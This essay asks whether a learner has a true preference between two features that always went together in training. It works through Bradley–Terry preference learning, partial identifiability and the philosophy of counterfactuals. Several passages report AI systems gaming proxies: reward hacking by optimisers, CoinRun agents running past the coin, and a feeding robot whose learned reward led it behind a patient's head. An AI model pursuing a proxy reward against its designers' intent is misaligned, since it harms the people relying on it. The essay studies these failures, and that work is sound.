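# Is there a true preference between features that were perfectly correlated in training?

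## The question, with two features that have always gone together

Someone who prefers one outcome to another would choose it, or judges it better, when both are available. People form preferences from experience, and engineers train machines on records of people's choices and ratings. In both cases the experience is limited, and two features of the outcomes may always have risen and fallen together in it. If a later choice is between an outcome with more of one feature and an outcome with more of the other, one can ask which feature the preference was for all along. Philosophers face this question when they study concepts that don't clearly apply in unusual cases, and machine-learning researchers face it when a trained system fails in an unfamiliar situation. The question may not always have an answer.

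Researchers measure happiness in two ways, which makes it a convenient example. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the yearly World Happiness Report, separates how people rate their lives from how they feel. For the rating, interviewers ask people to picture a ladder, with the worst possible life at 0 and the best possible at 10, and to give their own life a number. For the feeling, they ask whether people laughed, enjoyed themselves or did something interesting the day before, and average the yes and no answers. We call the ladder rating life evaluation, or L, and the feeling score positive emotion, or E. For simplicity, we put E on a 0-to-10 scale too. Each is a *feature*, a measurable way in which outcomes differ.

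Now suppose that every life a certain person has come across scored the same on both. Writing each life as (E, L), the person has met (2, 2), (5, 5) and (8, 8), and likes the higher ones better. These are the *training cases*, the cases from which a person, an animal or a machine learns a preference. Suppose also that a *reward*, a number that is higher for better outcomes, sums up how good each life is by the person's lights, and that the reward is a weighted average of the two features:

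reward = wE + (1 − w)L

The *weight* w, from 0 to 1, is the share of the reward that depends on E. For the life (5, 5), the formula gives 5w + 5(1 − w), which is 5 for any w, and w cancels in the same way for (2, 2) and (8, 8). But w matters for two lives the person has never met: C = (9, 4), which is full of good feeling but rated poorly by the one who lives it, and D = (4, 9), which is the reverse.

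| w | (2, 2) | (5, 5) | (8, 8) | C = (9, 4) | D = (4, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5.25 | 7.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 7.75 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

C scores 4 + 5w and D scores 9 − 5w, so C scores higher when w is above 1/2 and D scores higher when w is below 1/2. Someone who cares only about pleasant days and someone who cares only about how a life rates on the ladder would give exactly the same score to every life in the training cases, but they would rank C and D in opposite orders. The choice between C and D is a *divergent case*, meaning an actual or imagined case in which the correlated features favor different choices.

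The three training cases are idealised, because they leave out the exceptions found in real life. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Gallup, the polling company, that life evaluation and positive emotion are "clearly distinct dimensions that are correlated", and national figures support this. In the data that Helliwell and colleagues analyse, having someone to count on is associated with higher scores on both, while income per head and healthy life expectancy predict a country's life evaluation but not its positive emotion. Finland tops the 2026 ranking for life evaluation, and six of the ten leading countries for positive emotion are in Latin America. The example adapts one from Slate Star Codex's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, which compares a Finn with a Costa Rican. By 2026 Costa Rica had also climbed to fourth for life evaluation, so the contrast is now weaker.

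### Features that could part, and features that could not

The question about C and D arises only because E and L *could* vary separately. Nobody would ask whether a carpenter who likes long planks prefers length in inches or length in centimetres, since no plank could have more of one and less of the other. The carpenter would choose the longest plank whatever weights we gave the two measurements.

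Whether one feature could occur without the other depends on the range of cases considered. A triangle with equal sides always has equal angles, so someone who had only ever seen triangles, and who liked the regular ones, might regard equal sides and equal angles as one property with two names. But among four-sided figures, a rhombus can have equal sides and unequal angles, and a rectangle can have equal angles and unequal sides. So to say that two features were *perfectly correlated* in training is to say only that neither appeared without the other in the training cases. One might still appear without the other in a wider set of cases.

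In the machine-learning literature, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version of this, using the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. The paper calls a maze "non-distinguishing" if every behaviour that is best for reaching the corner is also best for reaching the cheese, and "distinguishing" if some behaviour that is best for reaching the corner is not best for reaching the cheese. The lives (2, 2), (5, 5) and (8, 8) are non-distinguishing in this sense, since whatever is best by E among them is also best by L.

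In that paper, the corner is the *proxy* goal and the cheese is the true one. Calling a feature a "proxy" often implies that it isn't what someone really wants. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about two methods of training AI on human preferences, lists long-windedness, flattery and apparent success as "spurious features", which correlate with true value in training but do not determine it. That is reasonable for flattery, but nobody has yet established which of E and L is the true value, or whether either is. Here, a *proxy feature* means one that goes along with what someone wants in the cases seen, whether or not they want the feature itself. By that definition, E and L are both proxy features, and calling either one a proxy doesn't imply anything about which is the true value.

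### How the features come apart

Sometimes two features separate because circumstances change. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI system that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. One day the station's wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" from then on. Until that day, an answer that matched the report also matched the weather. E and L may separate in a similar way for a person who moves to another country or falls ill.

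New technology can separate such features on a larger scale. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people pursue food and love rather than as many descendants as possible. Love and descendants usually went together for most of human history, until contraception let people have one without the other. Slate Star Codex predicts a similar split between versions of utilitarianism, the moral view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. The versions mostly agree as long as creating and destroying people is hard. If it becomes easy, one version implies filling the world with new people while another implies having none.

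Thought experiments can raise the question without any technology. An example of C is a pill that makes every day delightful but leaves the person who takes it thinking, on reflection, that their life has gone rather badly. Something like D would be a person who spends forty grim years on a piece of work and judges, correctly by their own standards, that the years were worth it. It is unclear how far a person's verdict on an imagined life predicts what they would do with a real one.

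An optimiser, meaning any process that searches for the option with the highest score, can also break the correlation itself. This last route is the one that most worries people who build AI systems. Suppose a city can afford any mix of E and L for its residents that adds up to 13, with neither above 9, and its officials have always split the money evenly. Residents' lives come out at (6.5, 6.5), and anyone studying the city finds the two features perfectly correlated. Then the city hands the budget to a program that maximises E, and the program delivers (9, 4), which is C. (A program that maximised L would deliver D.) The correlation had held because nobody was pushing on one feature alone, and the program broke it without any change in the world outside.

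Researchers call the bad version of this reward hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it as an agent performing well by a proxy reward and poorly by the true one. Even a small difference between the two rewards can be enough. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stop at a state that is useful only as a step towards a much more valuable goal. If the proxy gives even a little reward for being in that state, the agent with the highest average proxy reward stays there permanently. Staying brings a small, steady reward, whereas reaching the goal commits the agent to a very long spell in an ordinary state afterwards. Divergent cases occasionally arise by accident, but an optimiser will produce one whenever that gives the highest score. A divergence that was rare or absent in training can therefore become normal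 once a capable system is at work.

### What the data show, what a system tracks, what the person prefers

People who discuss such cases often conflate three questions: what an observer can learn from the training cases, what a system trained on them tracks, and what the person's own preference tracks.

As the table above shows, an observer learns nothing about w from the training cases, and more lives with equal scores would not help. Friedl and colleagues call this "goal-environment ambiguity", which they define as two goals making the same behaviour optimal in every training condition. In their example, a system learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. Even if every training label is right, the system may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or which label the engineer would give. These predictions differ only on code with bugs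 too subtle for the engineer to catch.

A trained system still does something when the features are separated, and we can observe what it does. CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs right, past obstacles, to reach a coin. When the coin is always at the right-hand end, "get the coin" and "go to the right" are equivalent rewards, as *CoinRun* (2023) notes. Langosco and colleagues trained neural networks on such levels and then put the coin elsewhere, and the character generally ran past it to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the same result. The trained network therefore behaved in a definite way even though the training levels didn't distinguish between the two rewards.

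Whether that behaviour was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted. In CoinRun, the designers wanted the agent to get the coin from the start and could have said so. But Langosco and colleagues also trained a network to reach a yellow diagonal line, and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem. They call this a failure only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". That condition is needed, because a designer who had only thought about yellow lines might have no view on whether colour or shape mattered.

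Most technical work assumes an answer to the question about the person. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward signal in favour of the true goal even in the distinguishing mazes, and they suggest that later work might treat the true goal as underspecified there. The assumption is harmless for cheese, but for E and L it presupposes what is in dispute. The person's preference also can't be inferred from the machine's behaviour. A person whose weight is 0.7 might rate thousands of lives with equal scores on E and L, and a network trained on those ratings might behave as if the weight were 0.1, though every rating would fit both weights. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, observes that efforts to give AI systems human values tend to treat preferences as the concrete form those values take, an assumption that philosophers increasingly doubt. The difficulty with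 C and D arises earlier, because it is unclear whether the preference has enough content for anyone to copy.

### Not knowing the weight, and there being no weight

If nobody can say what the person's w is, the reason might be ignorance. In the summer of 1846, astronomers had inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but none had knowingly seen the planet. In September Johann Galle found it with a telescope, about one degree from where they had calculated. Neptune had a position all along, and the calculation was slightly wrong. Likewise, w may have a true value even if it is *unidentifiable* from the training cases, meaning that nobody could recover it from any number of them. A guess of 0.7 would then be correct or incorrect.

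Or w might be like Hamlet's blood type, which nobody can discover because Shakespeare never gave him one. If so, w is *indeterminate*, meaning that it has no true value, and someone who fails to find one has missed nothing. Several reward functions then fit all the relevant facts about the person, including their choices, feelings and considered judgements. Each of these functions is an *admissible reading* of the preference. Confidently announcing that w is 0.7 would be a different kind of mistake, because it would single out one reading when others fit equally well.

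A person can have no definite preference between C and D and still have definite preferences about most other things. Suppose the admissible readings run from w = 0.4 to w = 0.7. Then there is no fact about whether the person prefers C to D, because C gets the higher reward on some readings and D on others. But on every reading, both beat the training case (5, 5) and lose to (8, 8), since C's reward runs from 6 to 7.5 and D's from 5.5 to 7. A weight of exactly 1/2 would be different, because it is as definite as any other value and makes C and D equally good (a *tie*).

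The training cases look the same whether w is unknown or absent, so the argument has to be about what the person is like before the features separate and what happens when they do. On one view, the preference already favours E or L to some definite degree, and a choice between C and D reveals that weight. On a second view, there is no such weight, only several admissible readings of the preference. On the third, the person had no weight while the features went together and acquires one when facing C and D, so the choice forms the preference.

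## What preference data cannot show when two features never part

People find it easier to compare two outcomes than to score one on a numerical scale, so researchers who want to learn someone's reward function usually show pairs of options and record which one the person picks. To work back from the picks to a reward, they need an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The standard one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give it in this form, where r(x) is the reward of option x:

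probability of choosing x over y = σ(r(x) − r(y)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the person picks each option half the time. If x's reward is higher by 3, the person picks x about 95% of the time. The person can therefore make mistakes, but makes them less often as the gap between the rewards grows. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) describes rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as wE + (1 − w)L, as standard in this kind of work.

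### Why the weight drops out

Take any two lives, and write ΔE and ΔL for the differences between their scores on E and L. The gap in reward between them is

wΔE + (1 − w)ΔL

If E equals L in both lives, then ΔE and ΔL are the same number, Δ, and the gap is wΔ + (1 − w)Δ = Δ. The probability of choosing the first life is σ(Δ), which doesn't depend on w. Someone choosing between (5, 5) and (2, 2) picks the first about 95% of the time, whether they care only about pleasant days or only about the ladder.

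The *likelihood* of a value of w is the probability of all the recorded choices under the model if that value is the true one. If the choices are independent, the likelihood is the product of their individual probabilities. None of those probabilities depends on w, so the likelihood is the same for every value of w, however many choices are recorded.

A Bayesian starts with a prior, which is a probability for each value of w, and updates it by the rule

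posterior(w) = prior(w) × likelihood(w) / sum of prior × likelihood over all values of w

Since the likelihood is the same for every value of w, it cancels, and the posterior equals the prior. Suppose an observer starts out 30% confident that w is 0.25 and 70% confident that it is 0.75. After a million choices between lives with equal scores, the observer's confidence is still 30% and 70%. A single choice between C and D would change it. The reward gap there is 10w − 5, so the person picks C about 8% of the time if w is 0.25 and about 92% of the time if w is 0.75. Seeing the person pick C once would raise the 70% to about 97%.

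Replacing the weighted average with a more flexible model makes this problem worse, because the data then put no limit on the reward of C. For example, a person might judge a life by the lower of its two scores, which would give C and D a reward of 4 each. Or they might take the average and subtract the square of the difference between E and L, which would give both lives −18.5. Both rules give exactly the right reward to every training case.

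Asking about the same lives in a different way would not help either. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons can't identify certain correlations in people's preferences among options, but that asking for the best of three can. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a similar result for a model that gives each answer an average reward and a spread. Multiplying both by the same positive number leaves every pairwise choice probability unchanged, but extra labels that compare each answer with two fixed thresholds remove the ambiguity. Neither method would recover w from the training cases, because a life with equal scores has the same reward under every w. Its chances of being the best of three or of passing a threshold are therefore also the same under every w. Recovering w would require questions about lives with unequal scores.

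### Why an estimator returns a number anyway

An analyst can still fit a reward function to these choices. Suppose it has the form aE + bL. In the training cases the reward gap is (a + b)Δ, so the choices carry information only about the sum a + b. If that sum is 1, then a = 1 and b = 0 fits perfectly, and so does a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, or any other pair that adds up to 1.

To choose among fits, analysts often add a penalty on the squares of the weights, which discourages large ones. With b = 1 − a, the penalty is

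a² + (1 − a)² = 2a² − 2a + 1

This is smallest at a = 1/2, so the program returns a = b = 1/2. It would then score C and D equally, at 6.5 each, though the person never expressed indifference between them. The value 1/2 comes only from the penalty, so it is not evidence about the person.

We can see this by changing the units. The survey's feeling score originally ran from 0 to 1, and we stretched it to 10 only for convenience. The table shows what the same penalty does with the same choices on three scales for the feeling score, while L always runs from 0 to 10.

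| Scale used for E | Resulting share of the reward that depends on E | Life ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.01 | D |
| 0 to 10 | 0.50 | tie |
| 0 to 100 | 0.99 | C |

When one feature has larger values than the other, a smaller coefficient gives it the same effect on the reward. The smaller coefficient incurs a smaller penalty, so the program attributes nearly all of the effect to that feature.

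Dropping the penalty doesn't remove the arbitrariness. Many programs start with a guess and repeatedly adjust each weight in the direction that improves the fit. When E always equals L, each adjustment changes a and b by the same amount, so the difference between them stays what it was in the initial guess. A program that starts at a = 0.3 and b = 0 ends at a = 0.65 and b = 0.35. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most existing methods similarly pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit and treat it as the true one, without estimating how much harm this could do.

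### When the features part now and then

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call perfect correlation "unrealistic in practice", which is surely right for most features. If the chooser makes no errors, exceptions to the correlation help identify w only when the two features favour different lives, because a life that scores higher on both has the higher reward for every w between 0 and 1. If one life is ahead by 4 on E and behind by 1 on L, it has the higher reward when 4w is greater than 1 − w, so someone who reliably picks it has a weight above 0.2. The choice between C and D puts the boundary at 0.5, and other pairs put it elsewhere.

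Kobalczyk and van der Schaar work out how common such pairs are when ΔE and ΔL follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with equal spreads and correlation ρ. The features disagree on a share

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

of pairs. To see why, write ΔL as ρΔE plus an independent part, √(1 − ρ²) times u, where u has the same spread as ΔE. Plotted on a plane, the point (ΔE, u) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. ΔE and ΔL have opposite signs only when it lies in one of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(ρ). When ρ is 0.9, each wedge spans about 26 degrees, and two of them make up about 14% of the circle.

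An earlier paper, *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024), uses the same geometry to calculate how well one choice reveals what kind of person made it. Half of the imagined users always pick the more helpful of two answers, and the other half the more honest one. An observer sees a new user choose once and guesses the user's type. The choice reveals the type if the features disagree on that pair; otherwise the observer can only guess at random. The chance of error is therefore half the share of pairs on which the features agree, or 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Here ρ describes the pair the observer sees the user choose from, not the pairs the observer later tries to predict. The last column of the table extends the calculation to ten independent pairs.

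| ρ | Pairs on which the features disagree | Error after one choice | Error after ten choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0.05% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 43% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 48% | 32% |
| 1 | none | 50% | 50% |

Kobalczyk and colleagues also trained neural networks on simulated choices of this kind, and the networks' error rates came close to the lowest possible. In the last row, the lowest possible error rate is no better than guessing, however many choices the observer sees.

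The table overstates how much can be learned at a correlation of 0.99, because its users never make mistakes and have only two possible weights. When the correlation is high, the pairs on which the features disagree tend to differ only slightly on both features. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the choice between two nearly equal options is nearly random. The information a choice gives about w depends on the square of ΔE − ΔL, whose average is proportional to 1 − ρ. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the share of disagreements to about a third but the information about w to roughly a tenth, so an observer needs about ten times as many choices for the same precision.

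Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the practical effect with UltraFeedback, a public collection of chatbot answers scored for qualities such as truthfulness and following instructions. They labeled pairs of answers using a made-up reward that gave truthfulness a weight of 1/4 and following instructions a weight of 3/4, then trained models on the text and labels but not the scores. Each training set had 15,000 pairs. As the correlation between the two features in the training set rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation fell from 69.3% to 67.6%. Accuracy on pairs where the features disagreed fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, where guessing would get 50%. The models had to infer the features from the text, which probably explains why they did only moderately well even at zero correlation. The correlation in the full collection is 0.63, so an ordinary dataset already has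 much of this problem.

A second experiment in the same paper includes a perfect correlation, but between what the labellers care about and what they see, rather than between two features of an answer. Some simulated labellers judged helpfulness and saw only requests for assistance, while others judged harmlessness and saw only prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour. The researchers then swapped the prompts and tested whether three kinds of model could predict the labels. All three scored between 53% and 55%. The most elaborate model had done best on swapped prompts whenever the correlation was less than perfect, but here it did slightly worse than the other two.

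An engineer who tests a model only on new data from the same source may not notice any of this. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward function for a simulated robot that feeds a patient. In most of the examples the spoon approached from the front, so moving closer to the mouth also meant moving further in one direction. After training on 52,326 comparisons, the reward function predicted 97.6% of the test choices correctly. But a robot trained to maximise it moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it, and fed the patient in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward.

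### Partial identifiability

The flat likelihood is a simple case of *partial identifiability*, where the data narrow down the reward function without fixing it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) defines identifiability in terms of a dataset that is both infinite and exhaustive. Exhaustiveness matters here because even an infinite number of choices between lives with equal scores would leave out C and D.

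Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) provide the general theory in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat a data source as a function that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce. Reward functions that produce the same data form a group, and no amount of data from that source can single out one member. For choices between lives with equal scores, all the weights from 0 to 1 fall in one group. The paper works out the groups for many kinds of data, including comparisons between whole courses of action, and finds that these comparisons do not constrain the reward at all for any step the agent could never reach.

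Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is used for. Skalse and colleagues count it as harmless if every reward function in the group leads to the same answer to the question being asked. For every w, (8, 8) ranks above (5, 5), and C also ranks above (3, 3) as long as the reward is a weighted average. But the ranking of C and D depends on w. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if a system learns its reward in one environment and uses it in another with very different reachable situations, the result will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

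They also point out that mistakes can make choices more informative. Someone who never errs reveals only that (8, 8) beats (5, 5) and that (5, 5) beats (2, 2). Someone who errs as the Bradley–Terry model predicts also reveals how large the gaps are, because the error rate depends on them, but still doesn't reveal w.

Lazzati and Metelli call the set of reward functions that fit the data the *feasible set*. It differs from the set of admissible readings, which must also fit facts about the person that never show up in the data. The feasible set here runs from w = 0 to w = 1, even if the person has a definite weight of 0.7. New data shrink it. For example, if an error-free person picks C over D, that choice rules out every weight below 1/2.

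Recent work has carried on in the same direction. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) first identifies the class of reward functions that would produce the same comparisons and then asks what it can guarantee despite the ambiguity. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, finds a further problem that remains even when the features do part. The Bradley–Terry model equates the reward gap Δ with the *log-odds* of a choice, meaning the logarithm of the odds of picking one option over the other. Xing replaces this with

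log-odds = η + βΔ

where β measures how much attention the person gives to the comparison and η is a default lean towards one option, perhaps because of its format or position. Suppose people choose C and D equally often. Their weight might be 1/2. Or it might be 0.9, with the difference so hard to see that they are guessing (β = 0). It might also be 0.7, which gives a gap of 2 in favour of C, with a default lean of 2 towards D cancelling it out. Xing proves that choice probabilities alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults, and that a prior, a larger model or more data of the same kind won't fix this. (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had proved a related result in 2018 about inferring goals from behaviour.) So data that separate the features are necessary for finding w, but they may not be enough without some independent check on how people choose.

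### A true reward by assumption

All this work assumes there is a reward to recover. Skalse and colleagues write, "Let R* be the true reward function." Knox and colleagues suppose that an unobservable "ground-truth" reward generates the preferences, and Tien and colleagues label their comparisons with a predefined "true" reward for each task. Xing defines the target as the evaluation that the system's trainer wants people to apply after considering everything relevant. The assumption is reasonable for researchers testing whether a method recovers its target. But a proof that two weights would produce the same data doesn't show whether the person has either of them.

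The flat likelihood therefore does not settle whether w exists. Inferring that there is no w from the fact that nobody can recover it requires a further premise, such as that a preference consists only of choices in the cases a person has already met. The claim that w exists but is hidden also requires a further premise, because these theorems assume a true reward from the start.

A Bayesian can't settle the question by collecting more choices of the same kind either. A prior over values of w from 0 to 1 gives no probability to the possibility that w has no definite value, but the Bayesian could add that as an extra hypothesis. A person without a definite weight would still prefer (8, 8) to (5, 5), since the reward gap is 3 for every admissible value of w. If that person chooses between these lives as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the extra hypothesis gives every choice in the training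 cases the same probability as any particular w does, so observing those choices doesn't change the hypothesis's probability.

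## The view that the chooser already favours one feature

The choices someone has made between lives with equal scores are compatible with any weight, but other facts about the person might not be. People have reasons for wanting things, habits of thought, and ways they would react to offers nobody has made yet. We call someone a realist about w if they think facts like these already favour one feature. On this view, the person already prefers C = (9, 4) to D = (4, 9), or the reverse, even if nobody ever finds out. The realist has to say which facts make this true.

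### What the person would choose

Sugar in a jar is soluble even if it never gets wet. Solubility is a *disposition*, and a person's dispositions are what they would do in various situations. The philosophy paper *Minkish dispositions* sets out the usual starting point, the "simple conditional analysis", on which a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in some way if it would respond that way on meeting the stimulus. For example, a wire is live at noon if it would conduct electricity on touching a conductor then. Likewise, the person favours C if they would pick C when someone offered them both lives, even if nobody ever does.

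From that one disposition, we could infer only that w is above 1/2. A definite weight requires a whole pattern of dispositions. C has a reward of 4 + 5w, so it is worth 7.5 to someone whose weight is 0.7. Mistakes aside, that person would choose C over (7, 7) but (8, 8) over C, switching at 7.5. D has a reward of 9 − 5w, so for D they should switch at 5.5. Suppose instead that someone would switch at 7.5 for C and at 7 for D. The first switch implies a weight of 0.7 and the second implies 0.4. This person would still favour C over D, but no single weight would describe them. Realism about the choice is therefore easier to defend than realism about w.

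There may not be a fact about the choice either. Perhaps the person would take C on a good morning and D on a bad one, and the phrase "if someone offered them both" doesn't specify which kind of morning it is. Assuming they can't refuse, it must be either true that they would choose C or true that they would choose D if *conditional excluded middle* holds. This is the principle that, for any A and B, either B would be true if A were true, or B would be false if A were true. The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who developed the standard theory of such conditionals, disagreed about it.

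Lewis and Stalnaker both evaluate "if A were true, B would be true" by considering possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The conditional is true if B holds in the closest worlds where A is true, meaning those that differ least from the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* explains that Lewis lets several worlds tie for closest, while Stalnaker does not. A standard example is whether, if the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian or Verdi would have been French. For Lewis, neither conditional is true, because a world where both are Italian is no closer than one where both are French. Stalnaker holds that one world is always closest, but that it can be indeterminate which. One of the two conditionals is true however the indeterminacy is resolved,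 so he accepts that one or the other is true without accepting either one.

For a person whom nothing inclines towards C or D, the two theories give these results:

| Statement | Lewis | Stalnaker |
|---|---|---|
| The person would choose C | false | indeterminate |
| The person would choose D | false | indeterminate |
| The person would choose C or would choose D | false | true |

The last row doesn't help the realist much. Lewis (1981) points out in *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals* that a conditional is true on his theory exactly when it is true on Stalnaker's under every way of breaking ties. He proves this for finitely many worlds. The two theories therefore agree about which conditionals are determinately true, and neither turns a tie into a preference for C. A realist needs one particular half of the "or" to be determinately true, which is a stronger claim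 than Stalnaker's principle.

Ordinary speech may seem to support conditional excluded middle. Williams (2008), in *Defending Conditional Excluded Middle*, observes that "No student would have passed if they had goofed off" sounds equivalent to "Every student would have failed if they had goofed off". That makes sense if denying that a student would have passed amounts to saying that the student would have failed. Probability judgements are also used to argue for the principle. Most people say there is a 50% chance that an unflipped fair coin would have landed heads if flipped, and a 50% chance that it would have landed tails. Since both can't be true, the chances add up to 100%, which leaves no chance that neither is true.

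Lewis had a counterargument based on the word "might". If the person might choose C and might choose D, he reasoned, then it is false that they would choose D and false that they would choose C. But "might" often only expresses uncertainty. Williams repeats Stalnaker's observation that people can sensibly say they might have missed a train if they had left late, but they believe they would have caught it. On Lewis's reading, this would be like saying "it's false, but I believe it". Likewise, someone who says that a friend might choose either life may just not know which the friend would choose.

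Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, make a stronger case against the principle. They imagine 100 identical fair coins, governed by real chance, that nobody ever flips. If there were a definite fact about how each coin would have landed, it might be that the first would have landed tails and the second heads, with nothing in the coins or anywhere else to explain the difference. Some philosophers accept this kind of result. *Consequences of conditional excluded middle* argues that the principle is valid and that physicalism is therefore false. Physicalism is roughly the view that the physical facts settle all the others, and rejecting it seems a lot to accept in order to hold that there is a preference between C and D.

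Todd and colleagues also explain why evidence from how people talk is weak. "Sam doesn't want to leave" usually sounds equivalent to "Sam wants to stay", but if the two were always equivalent, nobody could be indifferent about anything. Similarly, "she doesn't prefer C" can sound like "she prefers D" even when she has no preference.

But chance alone doesn't rule out a definite weight. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone whose weight is 0.75 picks C about 92% of the time. Perhaps no fact determines what they would pick on a particular occasion, but the 92% chance is a disposition, and given the model, it determines the weight.

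If people's brains work without chance, an offer with every detail filled in would have only one outcome, and Lewis and Stalnaker would have nothing to disagree about. But the realist would then have too many facts about what the person would choose. The person might choose C in one mood or wording and D in another, and the realist would have to say which circumstances reveal the preference. Specifying that the person is calm and fully informed would still leave many possible circumstances. Saul Kripke's objection to dispositional accounts of meaning is also relevant. People are disposed to make mistakes, so what they would do isn't always what they mean or want.

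The stimulus can also change the disposition. A dead wire might be attached to a device that makes it live the instant a conductor touches it. The wire would conduct if touched, but it isn't live now. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis discusses such cases, including one in which he and a coloured disc would change each other's dispositions by coming together. If being offered C and D made someone start to love pleasant days, "they would choose C" would be true even though they had no such preference beforehand. Lewis's repair was roughly to ask what the thing would do if it kept the property underlying its present disposition. In *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited*, Gundersen (2017) considers two further problems that other philosophers raised for the repair. One is masking, as when a fragile glass dropped in thick packaging doesn't break, or a person who prefers C picks D because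 their parents are watching. The other is mimicking, where something without the disposition gives the response anyway, as when a person with no preference picks C because a friend did.

### How the choice comes about

Williamson (1988), in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, sides with Lewis against Stalnaker and defends a position compatible with the principle that statements about what would happen are true only because of how things are. If that principle is right, a realist who claims that the person would choose C has to identify something about the person that would produce the choice. The principle is controversial, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether there could be "bare" dispositions with no basis. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, remarks in a footnote that if we had to say whether a struck glass breaks because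 of its fragility or because of the stresses frozen into it, we should say the stresses.

Two street lamps could come on at sunset every evening for a year, one using a light sensor and the other using a clock and a table of sunset times. Their records would be identical, but their mechanisms would differ even if nothing ever happened to make them behave differently. An electrician who opened them could see which was which and predict that only the one with the sensor would come on during a total eclipse. The electrician could also disconnect the clock in the second lamp and see it stop working, without waiting for an eclipse.

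A person's choices might depend on one feature in the same way. Suppose the person notices how a life rates on the ladder but chooses only by the feeling they get from imagining its ordinary days. An experimenter who could change one internal estimate at a time would find that raising the estimate of E changes the choice and raising the estimate of L does not. This would work even if the lives on offer were always ones like (5, 5) and (8, 8), because the experimenter would be changing the person's estimates, not the lives. Nobody can do this cleanly to a person, but engineers can read and change the numbers inside a computer program.

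The program from the previous section that ended with weights of 0.65 for E and 0.35 for L already favours E, and anyone can read those weights before it meets a divergent case. It gives C a reward of 7.25 and D a reward of 5.75. In CoinRun too, whatever made the trained character run past the coin was already in the network when the coin was still at the end of every level. Experiments on animals and networks suggest that learners often settle on one cue.

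That seems to me a good reason to be a realist about many machines, but a learner that has only encountered E and L together may not have a separate estimate of each. It might have a single internal quantity, something like "how good this life is", that rises with any sign of either. Changing that quantity would change the choice without showing which feature mattered. To find out, the experimenter would have to see how the quantity responds to (9, 4), and the response might depend on parts of the mechanism that training never exercised.

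People may also use more than one process. Someone's quick choices might respond to pleasant days, while on reflection they favour the life they would rate highly. We could describe both processes completely and still not know which one counts as the person's preference. A process can also respond to something other than what the person wants. A diner who orders from the photographs on a menu responds to how the food looks, but wants it to taste good.

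### Wanting one thing for the sake of another

The diner cares about the photographs only because good-looking dishes tend to taste good. Similarly, a person might care about L, a life they would rate highly, only because they believe that people with such lives have pleasant days. D would then give them the high rating without the pleasant days they wanted it for. Their preference would already favour C, with w equal to 1, even if they had always sincerely said that they wanted a high rating. Someone else might want pleasant days only because cheerful people get more done and end up prouder of their lives. For that person w would be 0, and D would be the better life.

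A person's wants can have this structure even if it has never affected a choice, because wanting L for the sake of E consists partly in how mental states depend on each other. The desire for a high rating is sustained by the belief that high ratings bring pleasant days, and would fade without it. The belief can support the desire for years without anything happening to test it. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis describes mental states by their causal roles, which include how they affect one another as well as how they affect behaviour. He also counts the roles they would have had in other circumstances.

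A person's behaviour outside the choice may also show that they want L as a means to E. When hearing about a new life, they might first ask what the days were like, and ask about the rating only if nobody knows. An observer could also tell them about a country where people rate their lives highly but rarely enjoy themselves. If they want L only for the sake of E, they should lose interest in the rating before anyone offers them C and D.

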